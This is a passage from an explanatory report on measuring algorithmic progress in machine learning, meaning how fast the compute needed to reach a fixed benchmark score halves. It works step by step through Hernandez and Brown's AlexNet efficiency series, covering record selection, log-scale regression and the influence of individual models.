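# Estimating how fast training compute falls from a few record-setting models

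## From a list of models to a halving time

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the fall over time in the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Better network designs, training procedures and data all contribute to it. It excludes progress in hardware, which makes each computation cheaper without reducing the number needed. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured algorithmic progress by holding performance fixed and recording how much computation successive models needed to reach it. Their six-entry series for AlexNet-level image recognition is still the best-known example. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. Researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less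 computation, draw a line through them and read off the slope.

The slope measures catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* distinguishes this from frontier progress, or how fast better algorithms raise the best attainable capability. The two can differ a lot because a catch-up series begins with the first model to reach the chosen level, and so leaves out the algorithmic advances that made that model possible. Hernandez and Brown thought this omission was large and probably made their own figure too low.

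### Training compute and the target score

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train the final version of a model, excluding failed runs and preliminary experiments.

Developers often leave the number unpublished, and then somebody has to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, describes two main methods. One counts operations. Each training example passes forward through the network to produce an output and then backward, to work out how each connection should change, and the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass. This gives

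training compute ≈ 3 × (FLOP per forward pass) × (number of examples) × (number of epochs)

where an epoch is one complete pass through the training data. In a language model the forward pass takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the formula becomes 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs. A model with one billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens once takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

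The other method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for this fraction in large runs. If the developers do not report it, guessing within that range can change the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

Estimates of training compute can be off by a large factor. Epoch AI's 90% bounds are a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* also warns that some authors count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others as two. Using one convention for the whole list doesn't affect the estimated rate of decline, because it changes every model's compute by the same factor. But a list that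 mixes the two can show a halving of compute that never happened.

The target score is the fixed benchmark result that every model in a series must reach. For the AlexNet series, it is 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A model's answer counts as correct if the right label is among its five best guesses. Each target score has its own halving time, and there is no reason to expect any two of these halving times to match. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) object to the whole measure as highly sensitive to the choice of benchmark and target score.

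Later models usually overshoot the target, so counting the compute for their whole training run overstates what they needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown had the learning curves, so they could count compute only up to the epoch at which a model first matched AlexNet. Most other analysts know only each run's total compute and final score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, limit the problem by comparing only models within a narrow band of capability.

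### Records and the running minimum

A record is a model that reached the target score with less estimated training compute than every earlier model in the dataset. The first model to reach the target is automatically a record. The record series is the list of records with their dates, and the running minimum is the lowest compute value up to each date. Plotted against time, the running minimum stays flat between records and drops at each new one.

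All five models in the following table are invented, and all of them reached the same target score.

| Model | Years after model A | Training compute (10¹⁸ FLOP) | Running minimum (10¹⁸ FLOP) | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 32 | 32 | yes |
| B | 1 | 48 | 32 | no |
| C | 2 | 16 | 16 | yes |
| D | 2.5 | 20 | 16 | no |
| E | 3 | 1 | 1 | yes |

B drops out because it needed more compute than A. D needed less than either, so it would count as progress if compared only with A, but it also drops out because C had needed even less six months earlier. That leaves A, C and E, which is just enough for Ho and colleagues, who fit a line only where at least three models qualify.

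B and D are discarded because their designers may not have been trying to save compute. A model can take a lot of compute to reach the target because it was built to score much higher or to run quickly on a phone. The records come closer to the least compute that anyone knew how to get by with. However, keeping only the records leaves two of the five observations unused, and in a real list the share is often larger.

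### Why the fit uses logarithms

The best straight-line fit to the raw compute of A, C and E starts at 33 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and falls by 10 × 10¹⁸ FLOP every year. It reaches zero less than four months after model E and then goes negative, which is impossible for compute. This happens because a straight line on the raw scale subtracts the same *amount* of compute each year, however little is left.

If y is the base-2 logarithm of training compute, a fall of one unit in y is one halving, whether from 32 to 16 or from 2 to 1. A downward straight line in y therefore means exponential decline with a constant halving time. The logarithm also suits the errors, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three is displaced by the same vertical distance anywhere on the chart. On the raw scale, errors in the estimates for the largest models, usually the earliest, would far outweigh the rest.

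Least squares chooses the line y = a + bt that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line as small as possible. Here t is the date in years. The standard formula for the slope is

b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

with t̄ and ȳ the averages of the dates and of the logarithms, and the sums running over the records. For A, C and E the dates are 0, 2 and 3. Measured in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP, the logarithms are 5, 4 and 0 (a different unit would move the line up or down without tilting it). The average date is 1.67 and the average logarithm is 3. The top of the fraction comes to −7 and the bottom to 4.67, so b = −1.5.

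The slope is negative because compute falls, and the rate, r, is its absolute value, 1.5 halvings of compute per year. The line does not pass through any of the three points. C lies 1.5 halvings above it, so C used 2.8 times as much compute as the line gives for its date, and E lies one halving below it.

If the analyst had kept B and D, the slope would have been about −1.34. A line through all five models tracks typical compute, while the line through the records tracks the lowest compute.

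### Four ways to state one rate

Authors report the result in several forms, all of which follow from r:

- halving time = 1/r years, or 12/r months
- reduction factor per year = 2ʳ
- orders of magnitude per year = r × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301 × r

The invented series has r = 1.5 halvings per year, so its halving time is eight months. Each year the compute requirement falls by a factor of 2.83, to about 35% of what it was, or by 0.45 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Hernandez and Brown call the halving time of compute an efficiency *doubling* time.

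The base-2 logarithm of a yearly factor is the number of halvings per year, and dividing 12 by that number converts it back to a halving time in months. A tenfold drop in compute per year is 3.32 halvings per year, or a halving time of 3.6 months. A slope fitted to natural logarithms has to be divided by 0.693 to give halvings, and a slope fitted to base-10 logarithms by 0.301.

Because the halving time is the reciprocal of the halving rate, averaging rates and averaging halving times give different results. Two series with rates of one and three halvings per year have an average rate of two, which gives a halving time of six months. Averaging their halving times of twelve and four months gives eight months. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so an author who combines several series should say which quantity was averaged.

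Yearly figures can also mislead when the underlying period is short. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. As a yearly rate, that is a 5¹²-fold reduction, or about 240 million-fold, which is implausibly fast for algorithmic progress. More likely, two developers released models of very different efficiency at nearly the same time, and converting the gap to a yearly rate raised it to the twelfth power.

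### The endpoint method

There is a quicker calculation that needs no regression. Take the first and last records, count the halvings between them, and divide the elapsed time by that count:

halving time = (t_last − t_first) / log₂(C_first / C_last)

where C is training compute. From A to E compute fell from 32 to 1, which is five halvings in three years, or one every 7.2 months. The regression gave eight.

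The gap comes from model C, which the endpoint method does not use. C raises the regression line because compute was still high after two years. If C had needed 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 16 × 10¹⁸, the regression would have given a halving time of 7 months, and the endpoint method would still have given 7.2.

With three records, the regression is only slightly safer than the endpoint method, even though it spreads its reliance over more models. If E's true compute was twice the estimate, the endpoint figure rises from 7.2 months to 9, and the regression figure from 8 to 9.9. Regression improves on the endpoint method when there are several records between the first and the last, and when these are spread out in time. The distances of the points from the regression line also give some indication of how well a constant rate describes them. The endpoint method offers no such check, because two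 points always lie on a line.

For some tasks, only two models are available. Hernandez and Brown compare original translation and game-playing systems with improved versions, and with only two models in each comparison, both methods give the same answer.

### Why the lists are short

A model can enter a series only if its training compute, its score on the relevant benchmark and its release date are known. Epoch AI names the first two as the bottleneck. Developers often do not disclose compute, and they have little reason to report a benchmark score once the best models are near the maximum, so few benchmarks provide comparable scores over many years. Hernandez and Brown avoided part of this problem by training most of the models themselves from public code. This was practical for image classifiers of that size but would be very expensive for current language models.

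The record rule then removes most of the remaining models. If there were no progress and the compute figures arrived in random order, the expected number of records among n models would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is 3.6 for twenty models and 5.2 for a hundred. A real downward trend produces more records, but an analyst who doubles the dataset should not expect twice as many points on the line.

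So the fit usually rests on a handful of points, selected because their compute estimates are low. An estimate can be low because the model was efficient or because the estimator erred on the low side, and the running minimum keeps such underestimates while discarding many overestimates. Revising one figure or adding one model can change the halving time noticeably, particularly at the start or end of the series. The straight line is also an assumption. Three or six points may be compatible with a steady exponential, a rate that changed partway through, or a few large jumps separated by years of little change, and these imply quite different amounts of compute for reaching the same target next year.

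## The AlexNet series: six records among sixteen models

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI released their study in May 2020. It centred on AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet contest and set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They found that by 2019 a newer network could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute, and they estimated that the compute needed had halved every 16 months. They compared this with Moore's law, the long-observed improvement in computer chips, which at one doubling every two years would have made hardware about 11 times cheaper over the same seven years.

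Very few people had tried to measure this before. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) still listed the study among a handful of earlier works on progress in machine learning algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu used a different method in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* and estimated a halving time of about nine months, with an interval that included 16 months.

### How they counted compute

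Hernandez and Brown used the operation-counting formula, with its factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes. An epoch is 1.28 million images, and they counted only the epochs a model took to match AlexNet. AlexNet itself needs 0.77 billion FLOP per image for the forward pass and trained for 90 epochs, so its total is

0.77 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 2.66 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Hernandez and Brown used a software library to count the operations per image, and checked its counts against other methods for several models. The number of epochs had to come from training the models. They retrained the older networks from public code, mostly examples that come with the machine learning library PyTorch, and used existing implementations of MobileNet and ShuffleNet. EfficientNet's developers supplied its epoch count from their own runs.

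The target score also comes from this public code. PyTorch's version of AlexNet reaches 79.1% top-5 accuracy, while the original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%. Scoring can explain part of such a gap, because Hernandez and Brown tested each network on a single central crop of every photograph, and some of the original papers used more generous procedures. "AlexNet-level" therefore means the level of a particular reproduction under a particular test, which is fine for a series as long as every model is tested the same way.

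Some of the reproductions were also less accurate than the original networks. The ShuffleNet v1 reproduction's top prediction was correct 64.6% of the time, compared with 67.6% in the original paper, and MobileNet v2's was correct 68.5% of the time, compared with 72.0%. If a less accurate reproduction also learns more slowly early in training, its compute figure is too high.

### What the learning-rate schedule did

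The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters. Developers usually start with a high rate and lower it during training. AlexNet's developers cut it tenfold by hand three times, each time the error on held-out images stopped falling. Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet on a fixed schedule, with a tenfold cut every 30 epochs. When they first trained the newer models, many reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the rate had dropped. The measured compute therefore depended more on the timing of the drop than on the quality of the network.

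So they replaced the sudden drops with a gradual decline for every retrained model except AlexNet. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. Reaching the target accuracy at epoch 8 instead of epoch 31, for example, cuts compute by a factor of 3.9.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because the developers of the newer networks had tuned them for final accuracy and nobody had tried to make them reach 79.1% quickly. Of the models in the list, only AlexNet had been tuned for AlexNet-level performance. Hernandez and Brown otherwise mostly kept the suggested settings. When they scanned starting rates and total reductions on one network, ResNet-18, the suggested values worked best. They expected that more tuning for early learning could only have increased the measured gains. Still, an adjustment they describe as arguably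 minimal changed individual results by as much as the step from AlexNet to GoogLeNet, the next record.

### The sixteen models

The table lists all sixteen compute values in order of publication. AlexNet's date is the entry deadline for the 2012 contest, and the other five records are dated by their preprints. The year is enough for the remaining ten models, because none of them would have set a record on any date in that year.

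| Model | Date | Epochs to reach target | Forward-pass FLOP per image (10⁹) | Training compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 30 Sep 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266.1 | yes |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 367.7 | no |
| GoogLeNet | 17 Sep 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | yes |
| ResNet-18 | 2015 | 15 | 1.70 | 97.9 | no |
| ResNet-34 | 2015 | 9 | 3.43 | 118.5 | no |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 118.6 | no |
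| SqueezeNet v1.1 | 2016 | 53 | 0.36 | 73.1 | no |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 2016 | 7 | 11.46 | 308.0 | no |
| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | 8 | 2.70 | 82.9 | no |
| ResNeXt-50 | 2016 | 7 | 4.29 | 115.3 | no |
| MobileNet v1 | 17 Apr 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | yes |
| ShuffleNet v1 (1x) | 3 Jul 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | yes |
| MobileNet v2 | 2018 | 16 | 0.33 | 20.2 | no |
| ShuffleNet v2 (1.5x) | 2018 | 13 | 0.31 | 15.4 | no |
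| ShuffleNet v2 (1x) | 30 Jul 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | yes |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 28 May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | yes |

The original table labels its compute column "teraflop/s-days". A teraflop/s-day is 10¹² operations per second for a full day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. But the printed values match units of 10¹⁵ FLOP, so AlexNet's 266.1 is about 3.1 teraflop/s-days. The formula under the table also omits the factor of 3, although the values include it. Neither error affects the ratios between models or the slope of a line through their logarithms.

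The per-image counts also appear to treat a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Counting them as two would give AlexNet about 1.4 billion FLOP per image instead of 0.77 billion, but would not change the slope.

The record-setting models reduced total training compute in different ways. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presents GoogLeNet, which was designed to make better use of the computing resources inside the network. GoogLeNet uses 2.6 times as much compute per image as AlexNet but needs only 8 epochs, or passes through the data, instead of 90. ShuffleNet v1, a network for mobile devices, needs 24 epochs but uses less than a fifth as much compute per image as AlexNet. ShuffleNet v2 uses the same compute per image as v1 and set a record by needing four fewer epochs.

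A smaller network doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. SqueezeNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with far fewer parameters, as intended, but it needed 53 epochs to do so, and therefore more compute than GoogLeNet had needed two years earlier. VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50 could go on to much higher accuracy, but they needed more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy than AlexNet itself did.

The list of records also depends on which sizes of each network the analyst trains. Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to suit the easier target, which cut its training compute by a factor of 2.1. That puts it at about 56 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, below GoogLeNet's figure, which would make it a seventh record (own arithmetic). But they used a scaling rule from the 2019 EfficientNet paper, so it would be odd to date the result to 2015. Even if it were included at the end of 2015, the halving time fitted below would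 change by only about 0.2 months.

### Fitting the line

The fit to the six records uses years since AlexNet (t) and the base-2 logarithm of each compute value (y). The average of t is 3.96 years and the average of y is 4.71. The last two columns list the terms that are summed in the least-squares formula. The arithmetic from here to the end of the fit is this report's own.

| Record | t (years) | y (log₂ of 10¹⁵ FLOP) | (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) | (t − t̄)² |
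|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0 | 8.06 | −13.23 | 15.67 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.96 | 5.94 | −2.45 | 3.98 |
| MobileNet v1 | 4.54 | 4.58 | −0.08 | 0.34 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 4.76 | 3.69 | −0.82 | 0.64 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 5.83 | 3.43 | −2.40 | 3.50 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 6.66 | 2.58 | −5.74 | 7.28 |

The products add up to −24.7 and the squares to 31.4. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a slope of −0.79, so the rate is 0.79 halvings a year and the halving time is 15.3 months. The compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

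The points lie close to this line. ShuffleNet v1 is the furthest from it on a log scale, with 24% less compute than the line gives for its date. MobileNet v1 is 26% above the line, GoogLeNet is 21% below it, and EfficientNet is almost exactly on it. Hernandez and Brown report that most researchers found the gains surprisingly regular and surprisingly large. However, AlexNet contributes half of both sums because it is much earlier than most of the others.

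The learning-rate schedule matters less for the halving time than for individual models. If smoothing the schedule had halved the compute of every retrained model except AlexNet, undoing it would raise the compute of the four records between AlexNet and EfficientNet but leave those two unchanged, and the halving time would go from 15.3 to 16.1 months. If the smoothing had cut compute by a factor of 4, the halving time would go to 17.0 months. The real effect was uneven, and that can also change which models are records. ResNet-18 uses less compute per image than GoogLeNet, so it would have entered the series if both had reached the target at epoch 31, as many models did before the smoothing.

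### AlexNet's date and the published 16 months

The fitted 15.3 months is slightly shorter than the published figure, mostly because of AlexNet's date. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of state-of-the-art (SOTA) efficiency records, gives the compute in correctly scaled teraflop/s-days, from 3.1 for AlexNet down to 0.069 for EfficientNet, and the dates Hernandez and Brown assigned. AlexNet's date there is 1 June 2012, four months before the contest deadline.

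With that one change, the halving time becomes 15.9 months. The list also dates ShuffleNet v2 to 30 June 2018, a month before its preprint, and using all of the list's dates gives 15.8 months. Both figures round to the published 16, as would the result for any AlexNet date before about mid-August 2012.

The date of 1 June is hard to defend for AlexNet's contest entry, because the organisers released that year's training data on 16 June and closed submissions on 30 September (ImageNet, 2012). They published the full results on 13 October, and dating AlexNet to that day would shorten the halving time by less than a tenth of a month. One could argue for an earlier date based on when the idea of AlexNet arose, but then the other networks' dates should move earlier too, because each network existed before its preprint.

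The endpoint method gives one halving every 15.4 months, since a factor of 44 is 5.46 halvings over seven years. If the period runs from the contest deadline to EfficientNet's preprint, the halving time is 14.6 months. The published 16 probably came from a regression, since 15.4 would normally round to 15. The choices of method and of AlexNet's date each move the result by roughly half a month, which is small compared with the errors in the data but enough to explain why different people get 15 or 16 from the same six models.

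### The two-model comparisons

Hernandez and Brown compared pairs of models to see whether other tasks showed similar progress, so each rate depends on one ratio and one time interval. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, gives the stated period divided by the number of halvings.

| Performance level | Original → improved system | Reduction in compute | Stated period | Published halving time | By division |
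|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | AlexNet → EfficientNet | 44× | 6 years | 16 months | 13.2 months |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet → EfficientNet | 10× | 4 years | 17 months | 14.4 months |
| Seq2Seq, translation | Seq2Seq → Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months | 6.1 months |
| GNMT, translation | GNMT → Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months | 3.8 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | AlphaGo Zero → AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months | 4.0 months |
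| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | OpenAI Five → Rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days | 26 days |

The figures in the table's two ImageNet rows are inconsistent. The AlexNet mismatch arises because the table uses six years where the rest of the paper uses seven. The ResNet-50 row is harder to explain, because a tenfold reduction with a halving time of 17 months would take about 56 months, but only 41 months passed between the ResNet preprint of December 2015 and EfficientNet. That interval gives a halving time of about 12 months. The paper also reports a 13-month halving time for the compute needed to *run* a network at ResNet-50's level, based on another tenfold gain between ResNet and EfficientNet over three and a half years.

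The tenfold figure is also uncertain. OpenAI's list of records gives 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, the slightly larger version that matched ResNet-50. Those numbers differ by a factor of 23, but the list has 10 beside them. If 23 is right, the halving time would be about nine months. Hernandez and Brown worried that their result might depend heavily on the target score, and were somewhat reassured that 17 months was close to 16. But since the 17 could be as low as 9, the comparison gives little reassurance.

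For translation, the systems had to match earlier scores on a standard English-to-French test. Hernandez and Brown took the total training compute of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and multiplied it by the fraction of the run it had needed to match the older system. The base version had matched Seq2Seq after about 20% of its run, so the reduction is

4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

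The Seq2Seq figure came from an earlier survey of training runs, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, whose estimates were meant to be accurate only to within a factor of 2 or 3. If the true value was a third as large, the reduction would be 20-fold and the halving time 8.3 months instead of 6. If it was three times as large, the halving time would be 4.8 months. The calculation for GNMT, Google's translation system, uses the same method with 68% of the large Transformer's training run.

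The dates are also a weak point. OpenAI's list puts ResNet-50, Seq2Seq, GNMT and the Transformer all in January of their respective years, but none of the preprints appeared in January. The GNMT and Transformer preprints appeared only about nine months apart, and using that interval instead of the stated year shortens the halving time to just under three months.

The figures for games need even more caution. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, trained with an estimated 4.4 times less compute than its predecessor AlphaGo Zero and had caught up with it after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, which gives the factor of 8. OpenAI Five learned to play the video game Dota 2 over ten months, while the developer changed the rules about every two weeks. OpenAI then trained "Rerun" from scratch on the final version of the game. Some of the fivefold saving came from Rerun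 having to learn only one version, and Hernandez and Brown could not work out how much. OpenAI's announcement of the study also puts the two systems three months apart, rather than the two months given in the paper, which would raise the halving time from 25 days to about 39.

They marked the results for both games as belonging to a different regime, because a single research group had produced each one over a short period. They also pointed out that another threefold gain in Go over five years would keep it ahead of image recognition. That is a much slower pace than a halving of training compute every four months.

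### The authors' own caution

The first major limitation Hernandez and Brown listed was that they had only a few measurements on a few tasks. Those tasks had all attracted a lot of investment and shown large progress, and they said it was unclear how far the rates would apply elsewhere. They gave the AlexNet halving time without an uncertainty interval and declined to say whether they expected the trend to continue. They noted that AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and that stopping there would have reduced the 44-fold gain to 30-fold.

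They did use the trend in one large calculation. The compute in the biggest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and by 2018 ShuffleNet v2 had reached AlexNet's accuracy with 25 times less compute. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute", the amount that 2012 methods would have needed to produce the same results. This applies a factor measured on small image classifiers to game-playing and language systems. They called the result more speculative than the rest of the paper, though on balance they thought 25 was probably too low for those systems.

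More records would have helped. OpenAI believed it had missed some efficient models, and it invited other researchers to submit them to the public list, where it planned to track new records. OpenAI last updated the list on 1 June 2020, less than two months after creating it. As of January 2025, the list held the same six AlexNet-level models.

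## How much a single model moves the estimate

The six AlexNet records all lie within about 26% of the fitted line, but some affect its slope far more than others, depending on their dates and their distances from the line. Except where a source is named, the figures below are this report's own calculations from the dates and compute values already given.

### Leverage

Leverage measures how strongly a point's date lets it pull the fitted line, whatever its compute value. In a straight-line fit to n points, the leverage of point i is

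hᵢ = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)² / Σ (tⱼ − t̄)²

The first term is the same for every point, and the second grows with the square of the point's distance from the average date. AlexNet came 3.96 years before the average date, so its leverage is 1/6 + 15.67/31.4, or 0.67. EfficientNet came 2.70 years after the average date and has a leverage of 0.40. MobileNet v1, which is close to the average date, has a leverage of 0.18. The leverages in a straight-line fit always add up to 2, so the average among six points is 0.33.

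Six points form 15 pairs, each with its own slope. The least-squares slope is the average of those 15 slopes, weighted by the square of the time between the two models in each pair. A point's leverage is exactly the share of the total weight that belongs to pairs containing it. AlexNet is in only five of the 15 pairs, but those five account for 67% of the weight.

A common rule of thumb is to flag any point with more than twice the average leverage. AlexNet's leverage is just below that threshold if the model is dated to the contest deadline, and just above it, at 0.69, if it is dated to 1 June 2012, as in OpenAI's list. With six points the rule isn't much use, and it is better to calculate how much each point moves the estimate.

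### Residuals and influence

A residual is the vertical gap between a point and the line, here in halvings of compute. It is positive when the model used more compute than the line gives for its date. Influence is how much the estimated rate changes when the point is removed. If eᵢ is the residual, b the slope through all the points and b₍₋ᵢ₎ the slope without point i, then

b − b₍₋ᵢ₎ = (tᵢ − t̄) eᵢ / [(1 − hᵢ) Σ (tⱼ − t̄)²]

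The residual multiplies everything else on the right-hand side of the equation, so a point exactly on the line has no influence, even if it is early or late enough to have high leverage.

The table gives all three quantities for the six records. For now, removing one record leaves the other five in place. The full fit has a rate of 0.787 halvings per year, or one halving every 15.3 months.

| Record | Leverage | Residual (halvings) | Change in rate if removed (halvings per year) | Halving time without it (months) |
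|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.67 | +0.23 | −0.086 | 17.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.29 | −0.34 | +0.031 | 14.7 |
| MobileNet v1 | 0.18 | +0.33 | +0.008 | 15.1 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 0.19 | −0.40 | −0.012 | 15.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 0.28 | +0.19 | +0.016 | 15.0 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.40 | −0.01 | −0.001 | 15.3 |

EfficientNet has the second-highest leverage but the least influence. Removing it changes the halving time by about 0.02 months. ShuffleNet v1 has the largest residual, but it sits near the middle of the period, so removing it changes the halving time by only a quarter of a month. AlexNet has the most influence, even though three other records lie further from the line.

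AlexNet's residual is also misleadingly small, because a high-leverage point pulls the fitted line towards itself. AlexNet used 17% more compute than the fitted line gives for its date, but 60% more than a line fitted to the other five records gives when extended back to 2012. Leaving out EfficientNet instead makes almost no difference to its residual, and the line through the five earlier records predicts its compute to within about 1%. That is partly luck, since the epoch count used to estimate EfficientNet's compute is not nearly that precise.

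Low influence means only that a point's current compute value agrees with the other points. A different value could still change the estimate. If EfficientNet had needed half as much compute, the halving time would be 13.8 months. The halving time would be 18.2 months if AlexNet had needed half as much compute, and 13.1 months if AlexNet had needed twice as much.

### Where EfficientNet matters

Including EfficientNet raises the headline reduction in compute from 25-fold to 44-fold but barely changes the rate, because the larger reduction took ten more months. By the endpoint method, a 25-fold reduction by July 2018 means compute halved every 15.1 months, and a 44-fold reduction by May 2019 means it halved every 14.6 months. This is a good reason to quote the rate rather than the headline ratio.

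The jump from 25 to 44 depends on EfficientNet reaching the target in only 4 epochs. It uses nearly three times as much compute per image as ShuffleNet v2, and uses less in total only because it needs 4 epochs instead of 20. Mingxing Tan, one of EfficientNet's two developers, gave Hernandez and Brown that count after running an experiment with a warm-up of one epoch instead of the usual five. Warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. With the usual warm-up, the learning rate would still have been climbing at epoch 4, so the network would probably have needed longer to reach the target.

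The change is defensible, because Hernandez and Brown had also adjusted the learning-rate schedule of every model they retrained except AlexNet. But it leaves the last record resting on a special run by the network's own developer, and the result is sensitive to each epoch:

| Epochs EfficientNet needs | Training compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Reduction from AlexNet | Record? | Halving time of the series (months) |
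|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0 | 44× | yes | 15.3 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 35× | yes | 15.8 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 30× | yes | 16.3 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 25× | yes, barely | 16.7 |
| 8 | 12.0 | 22× | no | 15.3 |

At eight epochs, EfficientNet would need more compute than ShuffleNet v2 and would drop out of the series. The headline reduction would then be 25-fold, and the halving time would return to 15.3 months. A slightly worse EfficientNet therefore slows the estimated rate, but a much worse one has no effect, because the record rule keeps a model in the fit only if it needs less compute than every earlier model.

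The epoch count could also be too high. If the network's accuracy was checked only at the end of each epoch, it may have passed the target at any point during the fourth epoch. If it did so near the start, the reduction would be almost 59-fold and the halving time 14.6 months. Rounding up to a whole epoch matters much less for AlexNet, which trained for 90 epochs.

EfficientNet's training differed from the other models' in more than its warm-up. Hernandez and Brown trained the rest with the same standard optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the network, and mostly the same settings. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used a different optimiser and automatically chosen distortions of the training images, and they credit part of their gains to settings customised for the network. Better training procedures count as algorithmic progress. But if these changes would also have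 helped ShuffleNet v2 reach the target sooner, some of the 1.8-fold gain comes from the training procedure rather than the network. It isn't obvious whether they would have helped or hurt, because distorting the training images usually helps long runs more than the first few epochs.

A retraining reported in *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling* (2021) independently supports EfficientNet's final accuracy. The network's top-1 error was 23.6% after the shortest of three training schedules and 22.3% after the longest, compared with published figures of 23.7% and 22.7%. These results don't establish how quickly the network passes 79.1% top-5 accuracy.

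The compute figure also leaves out the compute used to find the design. Tan and Le used an automated search that scored networks higher for accuracy and for low compute per image, and Hernandez and Brown note that such searches widen the gap between the compute used in the final training run and the total. Leaving the search out is consistent with the definition of training compute, but it understates the total compute behind EfficientNet by more than it would for a network designed by hand.

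### The ResNet-50 comparison

For the higher target of ResNet-50-level accuracy, EfficientNet-b1 is the only later model. The line is therefore fitted to two points, each with a leverage of 1 and a residual of zero. Removing either leaves one point, which is not enough to estimate a slope.

Tan's count for this model was 71 epochs, again with the shorter warm-up. The count helps explain why the compute values in OpenAI's list (17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days) don't match the tenfold reduction stated beside them. At Tan and Le's 0.70 billion FLOP per image, 71 epochs come to 2.2 teraflop/s-days with the factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes, and 0.74 without it. The 0.75 therefore seems to omit the factor, while ResNet-50's 17 includes it. With the factor included in both, compute falls about 7.7-fold between the two preprints, with a halving time of about 14 months. This removes the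 main reason for suspecting a nine-month halving time.

If EfficientNet-b1's compute were off by a factor of 2, the corrected halving time could still be anywhere from about 10 to 21 months. The corrected figure also only weakly confirms the AlexNet result, because both comparisons end with networks from the same family, trained with the same recipe, and the same person supplied both epoch counts.

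### AlexNet's last 28 epochs

The estimate depends on the first record as well as the last. AlexNet's last 28 epochs took 31% of its training compute but raised its top-5 accuracy only from 78.8% to 79.1%. Hernandez and Brown reported that leaving out these epochs reduces the overall gain to 30-fold, but they did not report the effect on the trend. Reducing AlexNet's compute to 183 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, with everything else unchanged, raises the halving time from 15.3 to 16.7 months.

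The problem arises because the target score is AlexNet's own final result. Accuracy improves very slowly near the end of a training run, so a tiny change in the target greatly changes the compute AlexNet needs to reach it. The later networks pass 79.1% early in training, when accuracy is still rising quickly, so the same change affects them less. Any series that takes its target from the first model's final score has this weakness, and the first model is also the point with the highest leverage.

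One error probably has the opposite effect. Hernandez and Brown understood that their version of AlexNet had a better initialisation (the starting values for the network's parameters) than the original. The original may therefore have needed more compute to reach the same performance, which would make the true decline faster than estimated.

Small changes to the first and last models' results can together move the estimate substantially. If AlexNet had stopped at 62 epochs and EfficientNet had needed 5, neither of which seems extreme, the overall reduction would be about 24-fold instead of 44-fold, and the halving time would be 17.4 months.

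### Removing a model changes the list of records

The influence calculation removes one point and keeps the other five. But an analyst who had never heard of AlexNet would have applied the record rule to the remaining fifteen models, and one of them would have taken AlexNet's place.

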